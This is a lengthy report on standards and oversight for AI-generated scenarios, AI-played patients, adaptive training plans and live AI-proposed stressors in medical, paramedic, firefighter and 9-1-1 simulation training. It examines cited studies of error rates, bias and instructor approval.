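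Access to recordings is likely to cause friction with vendors. INACSL's *Healthcare Simulation Standards of Best Practice Professional Integrity* (Xavier, Quinn and colleagues, 2025) limits access to people with a "legitimate educational interest" and leaves storage and destruction to each institution's policies. An instructor who reviews a session clearly has such an interest, but a software company that wants the recording to improve its product probably doesn't. A centre should settle this in the contract before the first session. INACSL's endorsement also creates a modest record of change, because a programme applying to renew it must emphasise what it has changed or improved since its last submission (INACSL, 2025). Introducing AI-run patients or debriefings would surely count as such a change.

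After a live burn, the instructor in charge files a report that lists the instructors and their assignments, the other participants, any unusual conditions and any injuries. An HSEEP exercise ends with an after-action report and an improvement plan. Both records cover what people did and what went wrong, but neither standard requires a log of software suggestions, the ones the instructor rejected or the model version in use.

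The joint APCO and NENA standard for quality assurance recommends that 9-1-1 centres review at least 2% of calls, with adjustments for very large and very small centres. This applies to real calls, and no comparable figure exists for an AI's assessments of practice calls. Nashville's staff check far more than 2% of the assessments in its training system. The agency then securely deletes the recordings, which protects trainees but means that nobody can listen again if a dispute comes up later. As part of an ethics-approved research project, participants could also refuse AI-assisted training without penalty. SSH's 2021 standards do not require a centre that simply buys such a product to offer the same protection.

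### What the AI guidance adds

The most detailed AI guidance for healthcare simulation carries SSH's name but has no role in its accreditation. *Future Directions for Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Simulation-Based Healthcare Education* (Patel, Bajwa and colleagues, 2025) recommends that institutions document AI-driven decisions and outcomes, audit their systems regularly and set up protocols for checking AI simulation tools for educational accuracy, relevance and ethical compliance. Three of its authors disclose that they founded or co-founded companies in the field.

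The most practical advice is on buying and building tools. To avoid simulation staff simply being handed a finished product, they and the AI developers should agree at the start on the intended use, the data the system needs, the accuracy it must reach and how its output will appear on the instructor's screen. Simulation staff should then help test the whole system, recruit users for a trial and keep working with the developers on changes after launch.

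Patel and colleagues also want programmes to check for bias throughout a system's life. One method they cite, ABROCA, compares how well a predictive model distinguishes, say, students who will pass from those who will fail in two different groups. For each group, a curve plots the share of correct detections against the share of false alarms as the cut-off score moves. The measure is the area between the two curves:

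ABROCA = ∫₀¹ |ROC₁(t) − ROC₂(t)| dt

Here t is the false-alarm rate. A value of zero means the model separates students equally well in both groups at every false-alarm rate. A shared pass mark could still be unfair, because it may produce more false alarms in one group than in the other.

This guidance is weaker than its wording suggests. Its recommendations repeatedly use "mandate", "enforce" and "require", but no accreditor checks them, and several apply only "as warranted", defined as whatever the circumstances justify. The guidance does not name who may approve an AI tool or stop it during a session. It does identify a gap that deserves more attention: several institutional ethics boards review research but not educational interventions, so a tool that needed ethical review as an experiment may need none once it is part of the curriculum.

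Cheng and McGregor offer a model for responsible adoption, based on their experience and their reading of the evidence. It covers how simulation programmes may use AI in education, assessment, instructor training, improvement of patient care, and research, with ethics, AI literacy, cybersecurity and governance as its foundations. For governance, they advise programmes to consider local policies with standard processes for oversight, accountability, impact assessments and ethical decisions. The model is a useful outline for a policy, but each programme must still decide who approves what. Cybersecurity is easy to neglect in a training room, but Cheng and McGregor include manipulation of the AI model among the threats. An altered scorer could pass or fail people without anyone noticing a break-in.

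Stocks and colleagues apply the model to debriefing and match the safeguards to the tool. Software that scores hand movements needs validated measures, while a language model that summarises a transcript for the instructor needs a person to check the summary. A chatbot that debriefs trainees directly calls for informed consent and protection of their psychological safety, because there may be no person listening. SSH's core standards already list debriefing by "an appropriately trained person" as an example of protecting psychological safety. Read literally, this example does not cover a chatbot working alone, but SSH presents its examples as illustrations, not fixed requirements.

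Guidance from medical and nursing education is broader. The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) published principles for AI in medical education in 2025, which start with a human-centred focus and also cover transparency, equal access, privacy and monitoring. AMEE, an international association for health professions education, published a guide to the ethics of AI in 2023 that discusses consent, bias and accountability. In surgery, the *Position statement from the Society of University Surgeons* (2026) supports AI that complements the relationship between educator and learner without replacing it, and calls for robust methods of evaluating skill. The National League for Nursing (NLN, 2025) gives nursing schools recommendations on staff development, resources and tools, and treats national standards on AI as a priority not yet achieved. All of this guidance is advisory, and a school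 could agree with it and still have no rule for how instructors oversee AI during training.

An institution can set binding rules for its own staff where the wider field has only recommendations. Corewell Health, an American health system, does this in its *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Procedure* (2026), which requires organisers and educators who use generative AI in continuing medical education to ensure that the content stays scientifically valid, free from bias, transparent and secure. The procedure follows guidance from the accreditor for continuing medical education.

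Some educators think existing simulation standards are enough to build on. In Laerdal's *15 Expert Tips for Integrating AI with the Healthcare Simulation Standards*, Jennifer Roye, a simulation educator who co-wrote the SSH guidance, calls the INACSL standards a "skeleton" for AI use and insists that people review what AI drafts. Laerdal sells simulation equipment, so it has an interest in making AI adoption look manageable. Roye is right about preparation and debriefing, where an instructor can read a draft before using it, but the standards offer less guidance on changes during a session.

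Emergency services have less AI guidance to draw on. Discussion of AI in 9-1-1 has mostly been about live operations, such as translation and non-emergency calls. For ambulance education, *SSH Joins National EMS Leaders to Define Core Principles for Simulation-Based Education* announces that SSH, the paramedic programme accreditor, the educators' association and the national certification body jointly affirm simulation as essential at every level of training. If these four bodies agreed on a rule for AI, it could reach almost every new paramedic in the United States.

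### The standards compared

| Standard or guidance | Force | Who is in charge or approves | Main records | Covers AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INACSL simulation standards | Advice; four are conditions of endorsement | Facilitator | Recordings, under local policy | No |
| SSH accreditation standards (2021) | Condition of accreditation | Programme director; specialists help with design | Policies, design documents, improvements, complaints | No |
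| Patel and colleagues | Advice | No named approver | AI-driven decisions and outcomes | Yes |
| Cheng and McGregor | Advice | Local policy decides | Local policy decides | Yes |
| US paramedic accreditation | Condition of accreditation | Medical director approves content and tests | Evidence of students' competence | No |
| ACGME programme requirements | Condition of accreditation | Programme director | Evaluations of trainees | No specific rule |
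| GMC *Promoting excellence* | Binds UK schools and training bodies | Qualified assessor who can justify the decision | None specific to simulation | No |
| AAMC, AMEE and NLN guidance | Advice | Schools and educators | No common requirement | Yes |
| APCO and NENA standards | Advice; some are conditions of certification or state rules | Agency and its training officers | Training records, call reviews | No specific rule |
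| NFPA 1403 | Binds where adopted | Instructor in charge; safety officer can stop the exercise | Burn plan, report afterwards | No |
| HSEEP | Doctrine; condition of some grants | Exercise director and senior controller | Events list, after-action report | No |

### Where older rules reach AI changes

HSEEP has the clearest rule for a proposed event. Controllers deliver what is on the events list, and the senior controller coordinates decisions about departures from it. If the bus exercise followed HSEEP, "casualty 7 stops breathing" could be listed as a contingency inject, with the conditions for using it. The controller beside the casualty could start it when those conditions arose. If it was not on the list, it would be a departure from the plan, and the senior controller would have to approve it whether a person or the AI proposed it.

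INACSL's facilitation standard similarly allows actors playing patients to give cues to manage unexpected events, but only under the facilitator's direction. For an AI-played patient, this means the instructor must at least be able to listen, correct the patient and end the conversation. A practice chatbot that trainees use alone doesn't meet this condition. The standard mentions individual training in virtual settings but doesn't specify who directs the patient there.

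In a live burn, the instructor in charge and the safety officer decide together when to light the fire, and a designated person who is not a trainee tends it. If a vendor connected adaptive software to the gas burners of a training tower, those people would still have authority over the flames. The live-fire rules don't cover the virtual fire in ProACT because nothing burns. That exemption is reasonable with respect to burns, but it leaves unaddressed the risk that a trainee learns bad technique.

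ProACT also shows a limit of HSEEP's approach. An events list works for a siren or a cardiac arrest, which starts at a particular moment, but software that keeps adjusting how readily flames spread produces no single event for a controller to approve. The practical alternative is to approve a range of values in advance, but none of these standards sets out how wide that range may be or who should test its extremes.

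The standards do not require a new pilot test when a vendor replaces the model behind a simulated patient. SSH expects a maintenance policy with a schedule and a responsible member of staff, which suits physical faults such as a worn valve in a manikin. But a language model's behaviour can change overnight while all the equipment still works. Patel and colleagues recommend monitoring for this kind of drift, but a centre that wants such monitoring has to require it in its contract and its own policy.

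SSH requires programmes to evaluate every simulation educator at least once a year, using at least two sources, such as peer review and trainees' ratings. A general staff appraisal does not count unless it covers simulation teaching. SSH also expects educators to be suited to the subject they teach. For example, a radiologist without airway experience should probably not teach airway management to anaesthesia students. An AI tutor can coach hundreds of trainees on airway management without either check, because the standards treat it as equipment.

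## Approving AI-written scenarios and training plans before a session

Simulation standards call for a design process and a pilot test but give little guidance on how to examine a draft that a model wrote in under a minute. AI drafting can save a lot of writing time, which leaves checking as most of the remaining human work. *From prompt to platform* repeats an often-quoted figure of 24 hours of preparation for a scenario lasting 10 to 20 minutes, while Navarro and colleagues generated each of their mass-casualty scenarios for about four US cents.

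An expert can check some materials more fully than others. She can read a finished script in full. For an AI-played patient, she can only approve the underlying facts and instructions and test a sample of its behaviour. Software chooses a training plan using data about the trainee, so she needs to know how good those data are when she approves the plan.

No standard prescribes the following six steps as a sequence, but together they cover what the standards and studies ask for.

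| Step | What to decide | Who is competent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Learning goal | What trainees should be able to do afterwards | The instructor who teaches the skill |
| 2. Accuracy | Whether findings, treatments and protocol steps are right | A clinician practising in that specialty; for emergency calls, a quality-assurance officer who knows the local protocol |
| 3. Portrayal | Whether patients and bystanders are varied and fairly drawn | The instructor, with someone who knows the group portrayed |
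| 4. Safety limits | What the AI may change, and how far | The instructor running the session and whoever answers for participants' safety |
| 5. Trial | Whether the scenario holds up when trainees make mistakes | A simulation specialist and an instructor who did not write the draft |
| 6. Sign-off | Whether to release this version for this use | A named person with authority to refuse, such as the programme or medical director |

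### Learning goal

Before prompting the model, the instructor should write the goal as an action an observer could see. "Reassess a casualty whose condition changes" justifies making casualty 7 stop breathing in the bus exercise, while "cope with pressure" is too vague to help the instructor judge whether an event belongs in the scenario.

*Playable Pressure* (Argasiński, 2026) gives an example of an event without a stated goal. The design documents for a Polish virtual-reality trainer for firefighters and paramedics include a giraffe that walks through an airport accident, attracting attention but changing nothing about the casualties. Ignoring a distraction can be a legitimate skill to practise, but then it should be the stated goal.

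The goal should also determine the scenario's difficulty. *MedSimAI* (Hicke, Sewell and colleagues, 2026) lets instructors set an AI patient's history, behaviour, vital signs and vocabulary, and educators at three medical schools helped design the system. But one third-year student found that the cases "were MUCH simpler" than those in the clinical exam.

### Clinical and protocol accuracy

The most detailed recent error count comes from a pharmacy course at Cairo University. Farrag, El-Zeiny and Ali (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for pharmacotherapy simulations*, had students work through leukaemia cases generated by four language models, using instructions that experts had prepared. Three experts then graded 103 session transcripts. Of these, 85 passed on teaching design and 84 on clinical reasoning, but only 60 passed on clinical accuracy and safety. Only 53 passed on all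 three.

| Kind of error | Sessions affected, out of 103 |
|---|---|
| Wrong or unsuitable drug treatment | 41 |
| Departure from guidelines | 35 |
| Treatments in the wrong order | 15 |
| Response to treatment misclassified | 12 |
| Invented or falsified evidence | 9 |
| Answer that did not fit the question | 5 |
| Content from a related disease | 4 |

A quick check would miss some of these errors. Several sessions cited a real drug trial, MORPHO, but gave it false results, so a reviewer has to open the source rather than only confirm that the trial exists. A plausible clinical narrative doesn't help much in judging accuracy, since 100 of the 103 sessions had one. Farrag and colleagues also found no significant link between students' satisfaction and the experts' grades, although the study was too small to rule out a moderate one.

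The 51.5% pass rate is a poor guide to current models because the sessions took place in spring 2025 and developers have since replaced all four models. The study's authors also graded the sessions, knowing which model had produced each one. The pattern of errors is more useful. Cases of chronic myeloid leukaemia, whose treatment is fairly linear, passed 62.3% of the time, while cases of acute myeloid leukaemia, whose treatment depends on several conditions at once, passed 40.0% of the time. By contrast, *Novel Evaluation Metric and Quantified Performance of ChatGPT-4 Patient Management Simulations* rated medical accuracy as excellent in practice cases for students early in their clinical education. Reviewers should probably spend most of their time on cases with many conditional decisions.

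Expert revision improves AI-written drafts. Navarro and colleagues had two raters with trauma life-support certificates score ten AI-written scenarios on a 100-point scale. The median score rose from 78.5 to 94 after revision, matching the median for two published scenarios. In the draft of a mass-shooting case, patients with abdominal gunshot wounds went for a CT scan after an ultrasound. The revised version reserved the scan for patients whose ultrasound was negative and added a massive transfusion protocol for unstable patients. A trainee who learned the draft version might have taken a bleeding patient to the scanner instead of the operating theatre.

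Reviews were quick, taking a median of 25 minutes each, or about four minutes per simulated casualty. The improved score offers limited reassurance because the revisions followed the raters' own comments and the study did not use independent, blinded raters. The scoring tool also does not measure triage accuracy or the use of scarce resources, which are central to a mass-casualty exercise.

A scenario can get a perfect score from reviewers and still have safety problems. *Development and content validity of an AI-assisted simulation scenario for orthotic fabrication* reports a content validity index of 1.00, meaning that all six experts gave every component 3 or 4 out of 4. The same experts asked for changes to clinical realism, materials and safety warnings. An approver should therefore read the comments and refuse approval if there is any dangerous error, however good the rest is. Farrag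 and colleagues graded this way, so good teaching design could not make up for a wrong drug.

In a branching case, the reviewer also has to check the paths that follow a trainee's wrong decisions. *Perceived Ratings of AI-Generated and Expert-Reviewed vs Clinician-Developed Virtual Cardiology Patient Scenarios* recommends checking how the patient's condition develops, whether each branch is plausible, and whether "rescue" routes let a trainee correct a mistake.

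The wider evidence comes mostly from medical schools. *Generation of Case-Based Materials Using Large Language Models in Health Professions Education* (Zouakia, Szymczak and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 72 studies, of which 59 concerned medicine and 18 concerned simulation scenarios. Most relied on small expert panels, which often found the material plausible and well structured, particularly after revision. However, factual errors, shallow realism and bias recurred, and no model was consistently best. A fire or ambulance service can use the checks from this research, but has little basis for assuming that the same error rates would apply to its own material.

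### Patients and callers without a script

An AI-played patient can go wrong even if the written case is perfect. *MedEasy* (Gao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) lists four ways: the patient may reveal information too early, leave out a detail the trainee asked for, contradict the written case, or agree too readily with the trainee's suggestions. Agreeing too readily is particularly harmful in diagnosis, because a patient who confirms every suspected symptom rewards the trainee for asking leading questions.

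One remedy is to base replies on facts that an expert can check. In MedEasy, one AI component matches the student's question to a predefined topic, and another answers from the case information on that topic. Examination findings appear only after the student chooses the examination. *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (2026) adds automatic checks for replies that reveal hidden information unnecessarily or depart from the behaviour set for the patient.

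*Sim911*, the caller simulator built with Nashville's emergency call centre, combines both approaches. Its developers first tagged 11,841 real calls by incident and by caller, including the caller's age, emotional state and any vulnerability. For each practice call:

1. Predefined tags set the incident and the type of caller.
2. The software retrieves past calls with matching tags, along with local addresses, a map and the call-taking protocols.
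3. A language model receives this material, an explanation of the task and examples of how similar callers spoke, and produces the caller's next reply.
4. The software checks the reply's format. A classifier then works out which incident the reply describes and compares it with the assigned one. Another model extracts any address, and the software rejects the reply if the address does not exist.
5. The user can rate the reply from 1 to 5 or reject it. After a rejection, the model tries again.

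The developers tested the system on instructions drawn from 2,641 past calls.

| Version | Addresses found on Google Maps | Replies matching the assigned incident |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 61.01% | 81.63% |
| Sim911 without its checking and correction stage | 89.11% | 89.48% |
| Full Sim911 | 99.19% | 98.42% |

The address result is convincing because Google Maps provides an independent test. The incident result is weaker because the software that filters the replies also scored them. Neither automatic check covers medicine, so a caller could give a real address and describe the right incident but report symptoms that make no clinical sense. The developers also adjust how strict the checks are to keep replies fast, so an approver should ask which setting trainees will get.

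### How patients and bystanders are portrayed

Bias may be invisible in any single case. Veenhuizen and O'Malley (2025), in *Demographic biases in AI-generated simulated patient cohorts*, asked two OpenAI models to generate 250 British patients each. Neither produced anyone under 25 or over 56. One cohort was 64.7% male and the other 92.8%, and in the second, 211 patients had the surname Smith. A case about a 45-year-old John Smith with chest pain is fine on its own, but a course full of similar patients prepares trainees badly for everyone else.

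Both models are now old, and the researchers deliberately gave no demographic instructions, so the result shows what happens when an instructor leaves patient demographics to the model. Instructors can remedy this by specifying the mix of patients in advance and reviewing the whole set as well as each case. *Artificial Intelligence in Script Concordance Test Development* also suggests looking for missing atypical presentations, such as women whose heart attacks do not follow the textbook pattern. In the Cairo study, every acute leukaemia patient was between 42 and 47 and had the same symptoms.

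Automatic scores are a poor substitute for human judgement here. In a test by Sim911's developers, a classifier recognised unhoused callers as the intended type with 73.94% accuracy, but a crude stereotype might score higher because it would be easy to recognise. In a survey, ten trainees, call-takers and training officers rated the portrayal of unhoused callers at 4.10 out of 5. People who have been homeless, or who work with homeless people, would be better judges. *Digital Standardized Patients* recommends regular sampling by experts in medical humanities and cross-cultural communication, with priority for human review of sensitive scenarios such as end-of-life care.

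Argasiński raises a different problem: distressed people can become interchangeable difficulty settings. In the airport design, the software can attach a pregnancy to any conscious woman and make any nearby bystander a grieving relative. Trainees have detailed options for examining a body but no comparable way to explain their priorities to the relative. Eight questions follow from the analysis, here in plainer words:

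- What professional skill does the event call for?
- Who carries the pressure, and is that person more than a stereotype?
- Does the design distinguish between grief, fear, scrutiny and danger?
- Are intensity, repetition and stopping under control?
- Can the trainee respond, or justifiably decline to?
- Can everyone reconstruct afterwards why the event happened?
- What does the simulation leave out or exaggerate?
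- Who answers for the adaptation and the data behind it?

These questions come from two design documents and have not been tested on trainees, but they are still useful in a review meeting, especially the one about responding. For example, if a relative in the bus exercise begs for news, the trainee should at least be able to say that someone will come back.

### How to write safety limits

Software cannot enforce an aim like "avoid excessive stress", even though the aim is reasonable. A usable limit specifies what may change, the permitted range or condition, and what happens at the boundary. Argasiński proposes bounded intensity, working pause and stop controls, minimum gaps between events, an instructor override and a record of trigger authority. The limits for the bus exercise might read as follows, using invented numbers.

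| Subject | Limit |
|---|---|
| Events the AI may propose | Siren, hostile bystander, relative asking for news, casualty 7 stops breathing |
| Excluded events | Death of a child; anything resembling an incident that a trainee has asked to avoid |
| Number and spacing | At most two stressors per trainee, at least four minutes apart |
| Condition for casualty 7 | The trainee has finished the first check of that casualty |
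| Changes without approval | Background noise between 55 and 75 decibels |
| Missing or poor sensor data | No proposals that depend on the stress estimate |
| Stop | Anyone may call a stop; noise drops and all AI changes end |

The condition for casualty 7 would have helped in minute nine. If B had frozen before finishing the first check, the proposal would not have reached the instructor's tablet.

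Limits also need to cover combinations. A siren, a shouting bystander and a dying patient may each be acceptable alone but overwhelm a trainee together. When software adjusts a setting continuously, as with ProACT's virtual fire, someone should test both ends of the approved range, once with good technique and once with bad.

Ordinary program code should enforce these limits, because a language model may not follow its instructions. The Cairo researchers explicitly instructed the models not to include material from related diseases, but four of the 50 acute leukaemia sessions contained it.

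### The trial run

Developers tend to test a scenario by doing everything right, but trainees ask vague questions, give the wrong drug and talk over the patient. This difference matters more for generative tools, because *Novel Evaluation Metric and Quantified Performance of ChatGPT-4 Patient Management Simulations* found that the simulation varied with the accuracy of what learners typed. At least one tester should make planned mistakes, another should press the simulated patient for hidden information, and a third should suggest a wrong diagnosis to see whether the patient agrees.

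Expert testing reduces faults but does not remove them all. Three independent experts validated and pilot-tested the instructions for the AI dental patients in *Feasibility of Large Language Model–Based Standardized Virtual Patients*. The patients did well overall, but coherence was rated lowest. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) argues for automatic screening that compares AI dialogue with that of human actors before anyone uses the tool. This could catch unnatural speech with little effort, but a patient that sounds like a human actor may still be clinically incorrect.

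If *n* independent runs produce no serious error, the true rate of serious errors could be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), with 95% confidence. That is 26% for 10 runs, about 5% for 60 and 1% for 300, so a handful of good pilots does not justify leaving an AI patient unsupervised. The calculation assumes that the trial resembles real use and that the model stays the same. Few centres can run 300 trials with people, but they can use software to play the trainees in most of them and have experts read a sample of the transcripts, plus any that the software flags.

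### Sign-off

A sign-off should specify the scenario version, the AI model and its settings, the guideline edition, the safety limits, the trainees and the purpose. For example, approval for formative practice with second-year paramedic students does not cover a certification exam.

Each reviewer should sign for the part she checked. If the medical director's signature alone covers everything, nobody can tell whether anyone looked at the portrayal of a psychiatric patient. The record should also list unresolved comments and give the date the approval expires. The approval should end sooner if there is a new model, a revised guideline or a different use, and the affected checks and the trial should then be repeated.

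### How PACE builds a training plan

PACE is software that recommends practice calls for 9-1-1 trainees. Its recommendations are harder to approve because a good scenario may still be wrong for the particular trainee.

Chen and colleagues drew up PACE's skill map with call-takers and training officers. Its 1,053 points are questions to ask, instructions to give, and conditions that determine which of these apply. Its 1,283 links show the order and dependencies of the points across 63 types of incident. After each practice call, a language model reads the transcript and marks each relevant skill as done, partly done, missed or not applicable. It also labels errors as slips, misconceptions or omissions.

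PACE's counts of success and failure, α and β, define a Beta distribution for each skill, a curve over the possible levels of mastery from 0 to 1 with its mean at α/(α+β). Suppose a skill starts at Beta(1,1), which treats every level as equally likely and has a mean of 0.50. The trainee then makes one error:

- If the model calls it a misconception, β rises by 1.5. The result is Beta(1, 2.5), with a mean of 1/3.5 = **0.29**.
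- If the model calls it a slip, β rises by 0.5. The result is Beta(1, 1.5), with a mean of 1/2.5 = **0.40**.

The trainee may have said the same words in both cases. Someone who gives an instruction in the wrong order may have misspoken or may believe the order is right, and a transcript doesn't always show which. If the software treated anything below 0.35 as weak, that one label would determine whether the skill counted as a weakness, and could change which scenarios the trainer sees.

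Mislabelling a trainee's error matters less as evidence accumulates. If the estimate starts at Beta(9,3), with a mean of 0.75, labelling an error a misconception lowers the mean to 0.67, while labelling it a slip lowers it to 0.72. A single wrong label therefore affects estimates most for new trainees and for skills they seldom practise, including responses to rare emergencies.

The label also affects the estimates for skills that the trainee has not used. PACE multiplies the observed skill's estimate by a similarity score, then averages the result with the similar skill's current estimate. With a similarity of 0.8, an untested skill at 0.50 falls to 0.36 after the misconception and 0.41 after the slip. As written, the formula can lower the similar skill's estimate even when the trainee is good at both skills. If both stand at 0.90, the similar one falls to 0.81. A trainer should therefore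 be able to see which estimates come from observation and which from similarity.

PACE then allows for forgetting. If θ is mastery at the last practice and Δτ the time since then, current mastery is

θ × (1 + κΔτ)^(−ψ)

Here κ sets the time scale and ψ is the trainee's forgetting rate. Mastery falls quickly at first and then more slowly. If κ were 1 per day, a mastery of 0.90 would fall in a week to 0.66 for a trainee with ψ = 0.15, and to 0.35 for one with ψ = 0.45. PACE estimates ψ by retesting skills after gaps of different lengths, so it has little data at the beginning, and for the first 15 sessions it only observes.

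After that, it chooses five scenarios at a time from 297 candidates, leaving out those that are too complex or whose prerequisites the trainee has not met. The method, called a contextual bandit, predicts how much each scenario would teach the trainee, given their weak skills, learning pace, forgetting rate and the uncertainty of the estimates. It adds some randomness to its predictions so that it sometimes tries scenarios whose value is uncertain. After each pick, it updates the trainee's profile before picking the next.

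PACE measures success by the rise in its own mastery estimates. If the language model marks some kinds of calls too generously, those calls will appear to teach more, and the software may learn to recommend them. Occasional checks by a person who has listened to the calls would help reveal this.

### What 95% agreement proves

Chen and colleagues ran PACE on 923 past training records, and its recommendations matched what the training officers had assigned in 881 of them (95.45%). The officers had made their choices without seeing PACE's, so the software could not have influenced them. This is good evidence that PACE rarely suggests something a Nashville trainer would find strange.

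Agreement with trainers' past choices is much weaker evidence that the suggestions are right. Those choices reflect the trainers' habits and time pressure, and Nashville's initial training leaves out most kinds of real incident, so software that reproduces the choices could reproduce their gaps. Chen and colleagues also give no agreement rate for a simpler method, such as always practising the weakest skill, so it is hard to tell how demanding the test was.

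If PACE chooses better scenarios than trainers do, the improvement has to come from the 42 cases where its choice differed from theirs. Chen and colleagues do not report who was right in those cases. An independent panel could judge them without knowing which choice came from the software.

The 19.5% gain in learning speed applies to the fast learners among 40 simulated trainees. They needed 22.19 sessions to reach competence with PACE and 27.58 with the best rival system. Simulated struggling learners needed 44.14 sessions with PACE and 47.88 with the rival, a gain of about 8%. The simulated trainees also had mastery levels, learning rates and forgetting rates of the kind that PACE estimates, which probably favoured PACE. Real trainees may learn in ways that the simulation leaves out.

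### Whether fast approval leaves time to check

PACE cut the average turnaround for a practice call from 11.58 minutes to 34 seconds. The average call in Sim911's study lasted 3.5 minutes, so a trainer who spends 34 seconds on a recommendation cannot have listened to the call it is based on. She can judge whether five scenarios look sensible, but she has to trust the error labels.

The comparison should still be with what trainers could do. A full review of one class's 432 calls would take 83 hours, which no trainer has. Spending 34 seconds on each call takes about four hours, which would leave time in an eight-hour day to review roughly 20 calls (5%) in full.

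The trainer should use those 20 reviews first on recommendations that depend on a single error label or on skills nobody has observed, and on any that contradict her own impression of the trainee. She should pick a few more at random, because a language model that consistently mislabels errors will produce recommendations that look reasonable. For each recommendation, the screen should show the trainee's words beside the label and let the trainer change the label and see whether the five scenarios change too.

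## Supervising AI changes while an exercise is running

Approving a scenario settles what the AI may do, but during the exercise the instructor still has to decide whether it should take a permitted action now and with this trainee, usually while watching several other people. The European project MED1stMR worked on this problem in unusual detail. It built mixed-reality training in which medical first responders wear headsets and walk through a virtual accident, where some of the casualties are manikins they can touch. The stressor suggestions described earlier come from the project's smart scenario control.

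### One change, from sensor to scene

Suppose a trainee is sorting casualties calmly and the software proposes a siren. In the design that Pretolesi and colleagues describe, the change starts from the five-second stress estimates introduced earlier and goes through four steps:

1. A random forest, a model made of many decision trees that each vote on the answer, produces the estimate from heart activity and skin conductance, which rises with sweating.
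2. A data platform lines up the estimates with events in the scene, such as sudden rain, to show how trainees reacted.
3. When stress falls below the threshold, the software picks a stressor and sends it to the instructor's dashboard with a reason ("below the 70% threshold") and the expected effect.
4. The instructor accepts, modifies or rejects it. An accepted change takes effect immediately, and the software logs the decision.

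The stressors come from a library. According to *NextGen Training for Medical First Responders* (2023), a report on the project's prototype, some are sounds alone, such as a barking dog that moves around the scene. Others combine sound and image, such as a lost child wandering around the accident site.

An instructor who reads "below 70%" needs to know what the percentage measures. In a random forest, it is often the share of trees that voted for an answer. It would then measure the model's confidence that the trainee is stressed, not how stressed the trainee is.

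The dashboard also shows live video, a heart trace, a coloured stress timeline, and performance figures such as accuracy and response time. The stress estimate can change every five seconds, but the performance figures update once a minute. A trainee who began making mistakes half a minute ago may still look accurate on the dashboard when the siren proposal arrives, so the instructor should look at the trainee before checking the performance figures.

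### Which changes wait for approval

In the bus exercise, there would be 960 stress estimates for four trainees in twenty minutes. No instructor can check them all, so the designers have to decide which changes to bring to her attention.

First responders consulted by the project were sceptical of full automation. *NextGen Training for Medical First Responders* reports that they feared a faulty signal or a wrong baseline could accidentally expose trainees to too much stress. They welcomed suggestions, though, because searching a library of stressors during an exercise adds to a busy trainer's work.

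Under Pretolesi and colleagues' compromise, high-impact changes need approval, while small ones happen automatically and the trainer can reverse them. But reversing a change may not undo its effect on the trainee, who will already have heard a siren by the time the software turns it off. In the airport design that Argasiński analysed, a casualty's sudden death can't be reversed at all, and bringing the casualty back to life would ruin the exercise even if that were possible.

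The direction of a change matters as well as its size. A wrongly added stressor can overwhelm someone, while a wrongly removed one usually just makes the exercise too easy for a while. There is a good case for letting software reduce pressure without waiting, provided it tells the instructor. Otherwise she may credit the trainee with handling a difficulty that the software had already removed. For the bus exercise, the division might look like this:

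| Change | Control | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Background noise within the approved range | Automatic; instructor can reverse it | Small effect |
| Removing a siren or quietening a bystander | Automatic, with a notice to the instructor | Waiting could prolong distress |
| Adding a siren or a hostile bystander | Instructor approves each time | Raises pressure on a person |
| Casualty 7 stops breathing | Instructor approves after looking at the trainee | Changes the medical task and is hard to undo |
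| Anything outside the approved list | Unavailable | Nobody has reviewed it |

Speech needs a different arrangement because nobody can approve every sentence of a conversation. Police Magazine's *First Look* (2025) describes a police simulator from MILO in which the instructor sets a character's level of compliance and some key phrases, and the AI improvises the rest. MILO's own expert says this lets instructors watch the trainee instead of inventing replies, which is plausible. The same method would suit a distressed relative in the bus exercise, but the instructor would still need a way to silence the character.

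Pretolesi and colleagues also let trainers choose among graded levels of autonomy for the software and change the level during a session. Giving the software more freedom when a session gets hectic is risky, because that is when the instructor is least able to notice a bad change. The researchers cite an old warning from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge that automation can add to people's burden just when something goes wrong. In hectic moments, it is safer for the software to make fewer suggestions and add no new stressors until the instructor asks for them.

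### Delays, silence and missing signals

A proposal should expire if the instructor doesn't answer it. If the system went ahead after ten seconds of silence, the instructor would only be able to veto changes, not approve them, and the busiest instructor would end up authorising the most changes. An old proposal should not stay on the screen, because B may have frozen, recovered and moved to another casualty by the time the instructor taps "accept".

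Waiting times between stressors keep the software from proposing new ones before the last has affected the stress estimate. Suppose a siren takes 15 seconds to affect the estimate. In that time the software processes three more five-second windows with low stress, and without a waiting time it could propose three more stressors. The trainee would then feel the effect of all four at once. The wait has to be long enough for the trainee's body to react and for the trainee to respond to the event, which usually takes longer.

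When trainees share a room, individual waiting times are not enough, because a siren meant for B also reaches A, C and D, and one of them may already be struggling. The software should count a shared stressor against everyone's limit and check everyone's state before proposing it. Pretolesi and colleagues leave open how to resolve conflicts when several trainees and trainers take part.

When sensors fail or the model's confidence is low, their design falls back on safe defaults, which the programmers have to define carefully. If the software records a missing signal as zero, it will mistake a loose sensor for a very calm trainee and make the exercise harder. The limits for the bus exercise already rule out stress-based proposals when the signal is missing. The software should also label the estimate "unknown" and leave the scene as it is. It should also leave the scene as it is if the instructor's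 tablet loses its connection, because she can no longer reject proposals.

### What trainers used in the 2023 trial

*Enhancing Mixed Reality Simulation Training Technology With Real-Time Performance Visualization* (Zechner, 2024) reports a 2023 MED1stMR field trial with 36 first responders and four trainers. Teams of four dealt with a bus and car collision on a highway and a crash in a tunnel. Researchers observed seven training sessions and interviewed all four trainers.

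At the start of the project, first-responder organisations listed 80 performance measures. The researchers merged similar ones, which left 54. The organisations wanted to see 36 of these live, but early testers found it very difficult to follow more than ten at once, so the developers chose a smaller set for the live display.

During the exercises, all the trainers checked whether trainees had given casualties the right triage cards, especially towards the end. They also found it useful to know how long each triage took. If a trainee spent too long on one casualty, the trainer could play the dispatcher and ask for a status update over the radio, which got the trainee to move on without interrupting the scenario. Trainers gave a few small corrections between scenarios but left full performance feedback for the debriefing, where they always used the recorded measures.

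The trial did not measure workload, but the staffing gives some idea of it. One trainer supervised four people and also voiced the dispatcher. *NextGen Training for Medical First Responders* says that the mental load on trainers is significant and grows with the number of trainees.

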